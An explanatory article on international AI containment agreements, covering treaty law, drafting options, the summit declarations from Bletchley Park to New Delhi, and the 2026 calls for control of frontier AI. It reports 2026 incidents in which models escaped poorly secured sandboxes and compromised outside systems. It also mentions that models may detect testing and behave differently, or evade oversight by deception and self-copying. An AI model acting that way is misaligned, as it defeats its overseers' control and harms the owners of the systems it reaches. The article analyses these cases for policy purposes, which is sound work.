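# International agreements on AI containment and the limits of rules written before the technology is understood

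## What an AI containment agreement is, and whether the Vienna Accords exist

An AI containment agreement is an agreement between states that limits what advanced AI systems can access and do, or who may build them. Such agreements mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers have drafted several and governments are discussing the idea, but as of November 2026 no containment treaty is in force. If states sign one in the next few years, they will do so before anyone understands well how these systems behave, which affects nearly every choice about the wording.

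The word "containment" has a narrow and a wide sense. In the narrow, technical sense, it means running a model inside a closed computing environment, usually called a sandbox, and making sure that the model cannot reach outside networks, other people's computers, passwords or money. The roughly 400 scientists who called for international containment standards in October 2026 used the word this way. According to a Reuters report on FBC News, they wanted developers to keep frontier models "air-gapped" at first, meaning physically disconnected from external networks.

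In the wide sense, containment also covers who, if anyone, may build the most capable systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances in capability before they lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks.

A state can accept narrow containment without giving up much, since the agreement restricts how its laboratories work, not what they build. Wide containment requires a state to forgo something that its rivals might secretly keep, so it depends on verification, the means by which parties check each other's compliance. Narrow containment is not easy to verify either, because a well-isolated server and a badly isolated one look the same from outside the building.

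### The name "Vienna Accords"

Searches of the web, the news and fiction found no signed agreement on AI called the "Vienna Accords" and no origin for the name. It works best as a label for the kind of agreement that states are now discussing. The name sounds plausible because conventions on diplomatic relations (1961), nuclear liability (1963), the law of treaties (1969) and the ozone layer (1985) are all named after Vienna. A similar name appears in *A Technogeographic Analysis of the 2034 Summit of Seoul*, a short story from State of Matter in which a United Nations committee produces "Seoul Accords" on how to treat artificial minds.

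Some websites report fictional AI treaties as news. Global Brief's *The Zurich Accord* (2026) describes the leaders of 195 nations signing a containment treaty on 2 June 2026, and it cites article numbers and an inspectorate for data centres. The site is not a reliable source, since it also reports that a civilian colony ship has left for Mars. Other pages describe an accord that the United States and China supposedly signed in Geneva in January 2026. Neither story is evidence that such an agreement exists. UN members spent the autumn disagreeing about whether AI needs a new international body, which would be unlikely if 195 states had signed a containment treaty in June.

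### Austria's bid for a UN centre

Vienna's one real connection to the subject is Austria's proposal, made on 28 October 2026, that the city host a centre for AI under the United Nations. State Secretary Alexander Pröll presented the plan, an initiative of Chancellor Christian Stocker, at an online meeting on the control of frontier AI that Finland and Norway convened.

The Chancellery's press release, *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (APA-OTS, 2026), gives two Vienna-based organizations as models for the AI centre. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The other is the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO), which monitors the world for nuclear explosions. The centre could supply expertise on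 assessing models, setting standards and building confidence between states. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, welcomed the bid, saying that AI "is developing faster than our ability to control it".

The comparison with the IAEA overstates the plan. The agency's inspectors check whether states are meeting duties they have accepted about nuclear material. In his 19 November speech, summarised in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026), Pröll said the centre is expressly not about new bans or additional regulation. He wants it to help states understand the technology, spot risks in time and trust one another. Such a centre could examine models and publish its findings, but it would have no rules to enforce. Vindobona's *Austria and AI Governance* had earlier described a possible oversight and testing authority similar to the IAEA, which goes well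 beyond Pröll's plan.

The bid is also at an early stage. The UN has decided nothing, and the cost and timetable remain open, according to News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt*. Austria hopes to have a plan for the centre's tasks, structure and funding in 2027. Krone's *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen* describes Geneva as ahead in the contest. Geneva is home to the UN's telecommunications agency and held the first UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, and Switzerland will host a global AI summit in June 2027.

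Süleyman Zorba, digital spokesman of the Austrian Greens, likes Vienna as a location, but in APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026) he complains that the Austrian government has failed for more than a year to set up the national AI supervision that the EU's AI Act requires.

### How a text becomes binding

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever the parties call it. A declaration, by contrast, states a political intention and creates no legal duty. A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and creates institutions but leaves the concrete limits to later agreements, often protocols, which are further treaties with specific duties.

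An agreement called an "accord" may be any of these or none of them. The White House accord of September 2026, for example, is a set of voluntary safety commitments by AI companies. FBC News notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

A binding international obligation starts with a mandate. A body such as the UN General Assembly or a conference of existing treaty parties decides that negotiations will take place and what they may produce. A weak mandate can keep a subject under discussion for a long time. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this happening in the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which run under a UN convention on certain conventional weapons. More than ten years into those talks, the experts had agreed on core principles, including that humans stay responsible for decisions to use weapons. They were still discussing whether any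 new instrument was necessary and, if so, whether it should be a political agreement or a binding protocol.

If the mandate allows a treaty, a chair or secretariat circulates a draft with disputed words in square brackets. An AI text might read: "Each Party [shall] [should] ensure that frontier models undergo testing [in isolation] [under appropriate conditions]." Much of the negotiation consists of removing brackets. The choice between "shall" and "should" decides whether the sentence creates a duty.

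The negotiators then adopt the text, by consensus or by vote. Under the 1969 convention, an international conference adopts a treaty by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Consensus gives every participant something close to a veto and tends to produce vaguer language. Voting avoids that, but outvoted states can stay out of the treaty. This is a serious weakness for frontier AI because only a few states have companies at the frontier. A large majority of other states could adopt a strict text that covers none of the systems it was written for.

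States then sign the treaty. For most multilateral treaties, signing expresses a state's support and its intention to move toward ratification. The state becomes bound when it ratifies, which usually means that its parliament approves the treaty and the state formally notifies the treaty's depositary. Between signing and ratifying, Article 18 of the 1969 convention obliges the state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, unless it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The treaty enters into force once it has the number of ratifications specified in its text.

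The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence shows how long an international AI agreement can take. According to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*, an intergovernmental body worked on the text for two years, with the EU and 11 non-member states taking part, before ministers adopted it in 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU, and its convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than containment.

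The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. Albania signed a month later, bringing the total to 21 signatories by the Council's count. In September 2026 the EU's ratification was still the only one, and it does not count towards the three required from Council members because the EU is not a member.

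Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis that draws on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, gives two reasons why governments sign and then wait to ratify. The first is that ratification takes parliamentary votes, legal review and sometimes new domestic law. The second is political, since entry into force would set up a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting that would interpret the treaty and monitor how states carry it out. Governments already get credit for signing, and Jimoh calls a treaty in this position "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but mostly a signal in practice. Delay is a problem for any treaty, but a bigger one for a treaty on frontier AI, because the models negotiators first had in mind will be several generations old by the time a duty takes effect.

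A state that ratifies a treaty can still limit its duties by entering a reservation, which excludes or changes the effect of a provision for that state. It may not enter a reservation that the treaty forbids or that conflicts with the treaty's object and purpose. A state can also withdraw under the terms of the treaty's withdrawal clause. If there is no such clause, the 1969 convention presumes that parties may not withdraw unless the treaty's nature or drafting history implies a right to do so, in which case they must give twelve months' notice. The value of any notice period depends on how long the departing state would need to obtain what the agreement forbids, which arms controllers call the breakout time.

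### What nobody yet understands about frontier models

According to Stol.it, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in July 2026 that the world is adopting AI faster than anyone, including its developers, can keep up with.

Developers create a model through a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than by writing its behaviour as a list of instructions. The model ends up with whatever inner workings achieve those scores. Engineers can look at every number, and researchers can trace some of the computations, but nobody can yet reliably tell from them why a model took a particular action. A treaty therefore cannot sensibly require that a model have no tendency to escape, because no inspector could check for one by examining the model's inner workings.

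A model's abilities are also uncertain. A test shows what the model did with the instructions, tools and time the testers gave it. If the model fails, another team may later get the same model to succeed with better instructions or more computing time. A test result therefore establishes a minimum for the model's ability but gives much less information about the maximum. This matters a good deal for any rule that takes effect only at a certain level of ability.

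Tests also differ from ordinary use. A deployed model is used by far more people, and in odder situations, than any test includes. It may run for much longer, or alongside other models. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, in which case good results would be a poor guide to how it behaves after deployment.

Research could well narrow the first gap. The other two look harder to narrow, because no finite set of tests can cover most of what a general-purpose system might do. Drafters who wait for complete knowledge before writing a rule will probably never write one.

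### The containment incidents of 2026

In 2026 several models reached systems outside their test environments. In some incidents, models got past poorly secured sandboxes and compromised external systems. According to FBC News, researchers believe the incidents exposed weaknesses in how developers test and contain advanced AI.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, interprets the incidents differently than they do. He did not sign the scientists' letter, and has argued that the incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, not an existential risk from AI.

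LeCun's reading has some merit, since a sandbox with a hole in it is an engineering failure, and better engineering would presumably have stopped at least some of the incidents. But his reading is compatible with strict duties of isolation, because safety rules for aircraft and power stations also exist to prevent engineering failures. It is an argument against containment in the wide sense, because if the fault is in the sandbox, there is little reason to limit who may build the model.

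The two camps disagree mainly about what happens as models improve. LeCun thinks a known defect has a known kind of repair. The other camp worries that a more capable model will find holes that the engineers did not know about, so that a sandbox adequate for this year's model fails against the next. The incidents cannot settle this, because a capable model would get through a weak barrier on either view. The second view would have much stronger support if a model escaped from an environment that competent outsiders had checked and found sound.

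### What a drafter can choose

A drafter facing this much uncertainty has to decide what the rule attaches to, how precise it is, and whether it can change.

A rule can forbid certain aims. If Anyone Builds It's *Article I*, the opening of a draft treaty against superintelligence, first bans developing superintelligence or seeking to develop it. Such a ban is hard to apply when nobody knows how near superintelligence is, and the draft cites this uncertainty as the reason for a second ban, on activities that "materially advance" toward superintelligence. The second ban has the advantage that outsiders can observe the activities it covers.

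A measurable quantity is easier still to check. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) bases its whole treaty on one, proposing a ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of computing power. Such a compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Drafters like it because large-scale computing needs chips and electricity, which leave traces. But training compute is only a proxy for dangerous ability, and it becomes a worse one as developers learn to get more ability out of each operation.

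A capability threshold is a level of measured ability at which extra duties begin. It addresses the danger directly, but it is subject to all the uncertainties of testing.

Agreements also differ in how precise they are. A precise rule fixes its content in advance, so its drafters must already know what will be dangerous. A general standard ("appropriate", "effective") leaves the content to whoever applies it later, with better information. When drafters know little about a technology, a standard is often the better choice within a state, because courts and regulators gradually give it a meaning. Between states there is frequently no such judge, and each party decides for itself what "appropriate" requires. Precise rules have a different problem, which is that parties can exploit loopholes in them. *Treaty-Following AI*, a proposal for AI agents that refuse to breach treaties, lists the ease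 of exploiting legal loopholes among the main hurdles for AI agreements, along with monitoring demands that states may find hard to accept.

The last choice is between fixed limits and limits that the parties can revise. Ordinary amendment is slow, and under the 1969 convention's default rules an amendment does not bind a party that declines to join it, so after two or three amendments different parties may have different duties. Drafters avoid these problems by putting technical details in an annex that the parties can change by an easier procedure, or by setting limits for a fixed period and asking a new body to work out the conditions for relaxing them. Either way, a state that ratifies accepts obligations it has not yet seen, which parliaments dislike.

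### One duty in eight forms

The table below gives different wordings of a simple duty, "keep the system isolated during testing". The wordings and the number in the third row are invented for illustration.

| Form | Draft wording | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No Party shall test a model with the aim of letting it act outside the test environment. | Accidents. A developer whose sandbox leaks never had that aim. |
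| Activity | No Party shall permit the testing of a frontier model on a computer with a connection to an external network. | Whatever a developer does not call "testing", such as training or internal use. |
| Quantity | Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations shall undergo testing only in isolation. | A smaller model with better training and the same abilities. |
| Capability | Any model able to break into a defended network without human help shall undergo testing only in isolation. | The first test, which takes place before anyone knows that the model has the ability. |
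| Precise rule | Test computers shall have no cable or radio link to any other computer. | Every other way out, for instance a storage device that an employee carries to the next room. |
| General standard | Each Party shall ensure isolation appropriate to the risk. | Any clear case of breach. The party under suspicion judges its own conduct. |
| Fixed limit | The measures in Article 5 apply for the life of this treaty. | Methods of testing, and of getting out, that appear after signature. |
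| Revisable limit | The Parties shall review the measures in Annex A every year. | Whatever happens between reviews, and a majority that decides to weaken the annex. |

The capability row contains the hardest problem. The duty to isolate a model begins when it has a dangerous ability, but finding out whether it has one requires testing it. If the test environment is not isolated, the discovery may come too late.

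One way out is to reverse the burden of proof by isolating every new frontier model from the start and relaxing the conditions only when tests give good grounds for it. Developers would then have to work with disconnected systems even when the model turns out to be harmless. The approach is also limited because no test can show that a model lacks an ability, only that competent people tried hard to bring it out and failed.

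A sensible draft would combine these forms. The treaty could state the general duty that no model under test may reach a system outside the test environment. A compute threshold could determine which models fall under the duty before anyone has tested them, and a capability threshold could add smaller models that prove dangerous. An annex could list the minimum technical measures, and changes to it could take effect after 90 days for every party that does not object. The ozone agreements were divided in a roughly similar way, with the general aims in the 1985 convention and the limits in a later protocol.

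A mixed draft closes several of the gaps in the table, but it still depends on honest reports about what happens inside laboratories, or on inspectors with the right to enter and check. The 90-day procedure lets a party with a strong reason to object escape the new measure, and that party may well have a frontier programme. A treaty also creates no duties for a state that never joins it. Austria's proposed centre is a response to the Finnish-Norwegian call for international control of frontier AI, and Krone notes that the United States and China are both missing from the call's list of supporters.

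## The AI summit declarations from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four summits on AI since 2023, and each ended in a non-binding declaration. The summits first addressed the dangers of frontier models and later also covered jobs, energy and access to computing. The early texts share the idea of a risk threshold, a level of risk beyond which a developer should not release a model, and this idea can serve as a measure for all the texts.

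To apply a risk threshold, somebody has to name a dangerous ability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, choose a test for it, and judge how much danger remains after the developer has added safeguards. There also has to be a consequence for exceeding the threshold, such as keeping the model in the laboratory. A capability threshold covers only the ability and the test. Because a risk threshold also takes account of safeguards, the same model might exceed it as a free download and stay below it as a closely monitored service.

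| Summit | Who endorsed the text | Strongest wording on dangerous models | Risk threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks | None |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU; ministers of 27 countries and the EU, without China | "plan to collaborate" to identify thresholds | Proposals due before the next summit |
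| Paris, February 2025 | 62 states, the EU and the African Union, including China but not the US or UK | "note" earlier voluntary commitments | None |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 87 states, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US and China | "recognize the importance" of security | None |

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the participants accept that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through both deliberate misuse and problems of control. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was probably getting both the United States and China to endorse the declaration.

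Each government took on little. Participants "affirm", "recognise" and "welcome" many things, but those verbs don't commit them to further action. They "resolve" to cooperate, support a research network and keep talking. On frontier risks, they resolve to "identify, understand and as appropriate act". Each country would build its own risk-based policies, which could differ with national circumstances and law. Participants only encourage developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

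The declaration sets no threshold, and the participants' account of the technology helps explain why. They describe the capabilities of frontier models as "not fully understood" and therefore hard to predict, and they put shared scientific evidence at the top of their agenda. That order is reasonable, but they set no date by which they would know enough to act and planned only to meet again in 2024.

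A smaller group went further on testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as supporters of closer work between governments and developers. China is not among them. The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul six months later, so the core group in the summit process did not include China from the start.

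### Seoul, May 2024

South Korea and Britain hosted the second summit, which produced a leaders' declaration, an annex on scientific cooperation and a ministerial statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces all three. The ministerial statement contains the most specific language on thresholds in the series. Ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could create such risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France.

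They had in mind models that could meaningfully help non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight, whether by getting round safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without human permission. This is the closest any summit text comes to defining a failure of containment as a line that models should not cross.

The promise was still loose. Ministers planned to collaborate on proposals "for consideration", and even those were an "ambition". The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* somewhat overstated this when it announced that countries were agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers also defined the threshold by the danger a model would pose without safeguards. Crossing it would therefore show that safeguards were necessary, but the statement does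 not specify what happens if they fall short.

Ministers recognised a role for themselves in setting up frameworks for "commercially or publicly available" models. That wording does not cover models that a laboratory is still testing, and the containment incidents of 2026 happened during testing.

Sixteen companies made a firmer promise at the same summit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung, G42 and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. China's government had not joined the ministers' statement, so Zhipu's was the summit's only Chinese commitment on thresholds.

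Each company agreed to publish a safety framework setting thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable unless reduced. Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* notes that the details were due before the French summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) catalogues the commitments, under which a company will not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards cannot keep the risk below its threshold.

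This supplied the consequence the ministers had left out. The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold, tests its own model and judges its own safeguards. It can also change the threshold later, and no other signatory has a right to object.

### What the companies did with their commitments

METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, looked at the three company frameworks available in August 2024, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that they shared a basic design. Each describes ways a model could cause catastrophic harm, including help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and the automation of AI research. The company tests whether a model is approaching a dangerous capability and, if so, protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against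 theft and restricts how it deploys the model.

All three companies had published their frameworks before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by only a few days, so the summit helped to spread an existing practice. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had signed up by February 2025, and about a dozen companies had published frameworks by the end of that year. Some signatories had not published one when the Paris summit opened.

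Publishing a framework is also easier than following it. The promise not to develop a model matters only when a company wants to proceed with one that exceeds its own threshold, and outsiders can seldom tell whether that has happened. They see the models a company releases, but not the test results it decided were good enough or a model it quietly abandoned. The published frameworks do not set a common threshold either, since two companies can use the same word for different levels of danger.

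Paris would have been the natural place to compare companies' Seoul commitments, but critics quoted in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) complained that the official programme gave companies no clear opportunity to report on them. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* describes companies presenting their safety frameworks in hotels around the city, at events hastily organised by the participants.

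The European Union has since done more than the summits to standardize company practice. Its Code of Practice for General-purpose AI Models directs developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Bruun and colleagues point out that the big companies were already considering these risks, but inconsistently.

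By January 2026 most major Western developers had signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused to sign, citing legal uncertainties, and no Chinese company had endorsed it. The code is voluntary, but it helps companies comply with the AI Act, which is binding law in the EU. The code therefore has a regulator behind it, which the Seoul commitments never had, but it covers developers from fewer countries.

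### Paris, February 2025

France organised the third summit with India and renamed it the AI Action Summit. The ministers' proposals on thresholds were due by then. The newsletter Transformer obtained a draft of the final statement, dated 30 January, and published it in full. Transformer's *Leaked* noted that the draft did not discuss thresholds or include a plan to develop them later.

Participants instead affirmed six priorities, including wider access to AI, innovation without market concentration, and sustainability. They welcomed a platform for public-interest AI, an observatory on AI's energy use, and a network of observatories on its effects on work. They did no more than "note" the safety commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul.

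Member states authorised the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate the text for the EU. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Commission then showed drafts to national delegations on 14, 21 and 31 January and delivered a final version on 4 February. The Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

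So for the EU's members at least, the bargaining was over before any president or prime minister arrived, and it had mostly weakened the text. Hersey (2025) reported for MLex, a regulatory news service, that successive drafts had scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection, the environment and global governance. Transformer's later article *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* describes the final statement as identical to the leaked draft. Jessica Galissaire, an expert interviewed by Euronews (2025), thought a weak text was normal when so many countries draft together, because looking for the smallest common denominator "often leads to a very weak statement".

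That better explains why a threshold would be weak than why there was none. The hosts had also chosen a different subject. Anne Bouverot, who led the summit for France, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction", according to Transformer. Long-time critics of the focus on advanced AI welcomed the change because it made room to discuss large models' energy use, bias, and poor performance outside the English-speaking world. An article on eTrade for all praised the move from speculative long-term risks to jobs, innovation and the public good.

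Those are good reasons to widen an agenda, but they do not explain why governments let a deadline pass without mentioning it. Even in a statement mainly about jobs and energy, they could have said in one sentence that the work on thresholds needed another year.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign, apparently for opposite reasons. Washington gave no official explanation, according to the Law Gazette, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". The Wire's *Paris AI Summit* cites a Financial Times report in which an unnamed official said that the language on international governance had put the Americans off.

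The British government said it agreed with much of the text but wanted more practical clarity on global governance and more on national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, gave the same reasons five months later in answer to a question from the House of Lords. But in *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. Bruun and colleagues report that some commentators attributed the refusal to disapproval of the summit's new theme and a wish to stay close to Washington.

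Drafters usually accept vague wording because it attracts signatures. In Paris, a government that wanted less international governance still did not sign, and the vague wording gave another government reason to complain that the declaration lacked substance.

### New Delhi, February 2026

*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, lists 87 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development as endorsing the declaration from India's AI Impact Summit. The list includes the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. Press counts vary slightly, and CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* later reported 91 endorsements by countries and organisations.

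The wording of the New Delhi declaration helps explain how all the endorsing states could agree to it. They "take note" of something six times, and the word "voluntary" occurs ten times, while "risk", "safety" and "frontier" do not occur at all. In the passage on security, governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. The threshold had already disappeared in Paris, and the New Delhi text also lacks the vocabulary needed to write one. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

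Officials worked quickly. An EU document of 15 January, listed in the Austrian Parliament's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026), only announced that the Commission intended to discuss a text. The revised draft of 10 February, in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the final declaration almost word for word. Three days later, EU delegations received the version that the Commission was to endorse, in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026).

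The hosts released the New Delhi declaration a day late. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was huge consensus on the text and that "we are just trying to maximise the number" of signatories, according to The Daily Tribune's *AI summit statement delayed to ‘maximise’ signatories*. He had more than 70 signatories and hoped to pass 80.

The United States endorsed the declaration, although the leader of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted in Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement*. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while rejecting binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the declaration gave Washington very little to object to, so the signature is weak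 evidence of what the administration would accept in a text with obligations.

Companies also made two new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, according to Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). One concerned sharing data about how people use AI, which Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes, and the other concerned testing models in more languages. TIME reported that they did not overtly mention what companies had undertaken at earlier summits. The Seoul commitments remained in place on paper, but the summit that should have followed up on them focused on other subjects.

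### The military AI summit of February 2026

The four summits dealt with civilian AI. Military AI has its own summit series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which held its third meeting in Spain in February 2026 after a delay of several months. Of the 85 participating states, 35 endorsed a non-binding text, but the United States and China did not. The Dutch defence minister described a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while an adversary remains unrestricted.

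Two weeks later, 87 states endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Neither text is legally binding, so legal force cannot explain the difference. More likely, the military text drew fewer signatures because it concerns things that armed forces actually do, and even a political promise about those might embarrass a government later. If so, states see a risk in signing some declarations, and a low number of signatures may mean that the text is substantive.

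Military talks also show how much can depend on one word. Bruun and colleagues recount that in the UN discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal" in the description of the weapons under discussion, while most states wanted to delete it. The majority argued that lethality depends on how a force uses a weapon and that the word could exempt systems that injure people or destroy objects. The chair's group explored a compromise suggested by the International Committee of the Red Cross, which would keep the word but state that weapons without lethal effects are not excluded. A containment text would invite similar disputes over "frontier", "release" or "testing".

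### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature between the Seoul and Paris summits, uses "shall" where the summit texts use "recognise" and "note". Each party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure that activities involving AI systems are consistent with its human rights obligations. It must also make remedies available for human rights violations caused by AI systems, set up oversight, and require that risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law be assessed and reduced.

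The convention also has a provision loosely similar to the release threshold. Each party must assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party decides for itself which uses are incompatible, and it does not have to ban them.

The exclusions matter more for containment. The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still respect applicable international law and the party's democratic institutions. For private companies not acting for a public authority, a party may either apply the convention's obligations or take other appropriate measures.

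Research and development on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A model that breaks out of a test environment and into a hospital's network would probably not be exempt, but one that breaks into another software company might still be. The drafters were writing about how institutions use AI on people, so they had little reason to settle such cases.

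The one text with legal obligations still needs more ratifications to enter into force, and even then it would not cover most of the activities that worry advocates of containment.

### Whether declarations achieve anything

Critics say the summit declarations do nothing. Defenders reply that the summit process led to government safety institutes, company safety frameworks and a shared scientific report, a claim the record partly supports.

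Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models, around the time of the Bletchley summit, but the declaration mentions only "relevant public sector capability". Britain's institute grew out of an existing taskforce, so some version of it would probably have appeared anyway. The cooperation that followed is easier to credit to the Seoul summit, where leaders stated an ambition to build an international network for AI safety science. Officials from a group of institutes held the network's first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names.

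The *International AI Safety Report* exists largely because of the summits. Governments at Bletchley wanted shared evidence, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to lead an international group of experts to produce it. The report was modelled on those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the full report followed in January 2025, and another edition came out in 2026.

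The report gives governments with no frontier companies an account of the risks that does not come from those companies, but it cannot make anyone act on it. Bruun and colleagues note that the organisers in Paris left Bengio's conclusions off the official programme, and RUSI says the report was discussed in a back room. The UN has since created its own 40-member scientific panel, which will also inform governments without prescribing policy.

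A government can found an institute and a company can publish a framework without anyone else's agreement, and scientists can write a report while governments disagree about what to do with it. But a shared risk threshold requires several governments to accept the same limit, including governments whose own companies might have to stop at it. Ministers undertook once, in Seoul, to work on shared thresholds, and the Paris statement nine months later did not mention them.

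## The 2026 calls for international control of frontier AI

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway brought capability thresholds back into diplomacy by launching "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" at UN headquarters in New York. The Call is a short, non-binding declaration. Its signatories want UN members to consider an institution that would bring states together when a model crosses a threshold, which no summit declaration had proposed. In October, about 400 scientists published a more technical demand for containment, and in November, France won support from governments and companies for another text.

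### Who signed the Call

The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories at launch, from the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, which probably explains why press counts differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission, while the Greek technology site Infocom reported 22 countries.

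Nine more countries joined soon afterwards, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*. That makes 29, counting from the Finnish list. The United States and China had still not joined by late October. Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed at launch either.

Most of the signatories govern countries that use frontier models but do not build them. According to Infocom, Stubb told POLITICO that the Call was a way to build momentum and that he aimed to bring in the United States and China later. He thinks some guardrails would serve both countries' interests. This plan is reasonable for a declaration, which countries can easily join later. It would be much riskier for a treaty, because the early members would accept limits that the main developers' governments had not.

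The organisers chose not to ask for a pause or a slowdown. Støre came close to asking for one in the launch announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them. The Call doesn't include this condition, so it contains nothing on containment in the wide sense, and any government can sign it without telling a company to build less.

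### The three demands

The signatories first want companies to adopt transparent safety procedures, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by qualified evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. "Mandatory" is a strange word for a demand addressed to companies, because a company cannot place itself under a legal duty. Legislation could impose that duty, but the signatories do not ask governments to legislate.

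They also do not specify who decides whether an evaluator is qualified or has sufficient access. An evaluator who can only send questions to the finished product learns much less than one who can switch off its safeguards, connect it to other software and give it several days to work. If the company chooses which kind of access to give, it has a good deal of control over what the evaluator will find.

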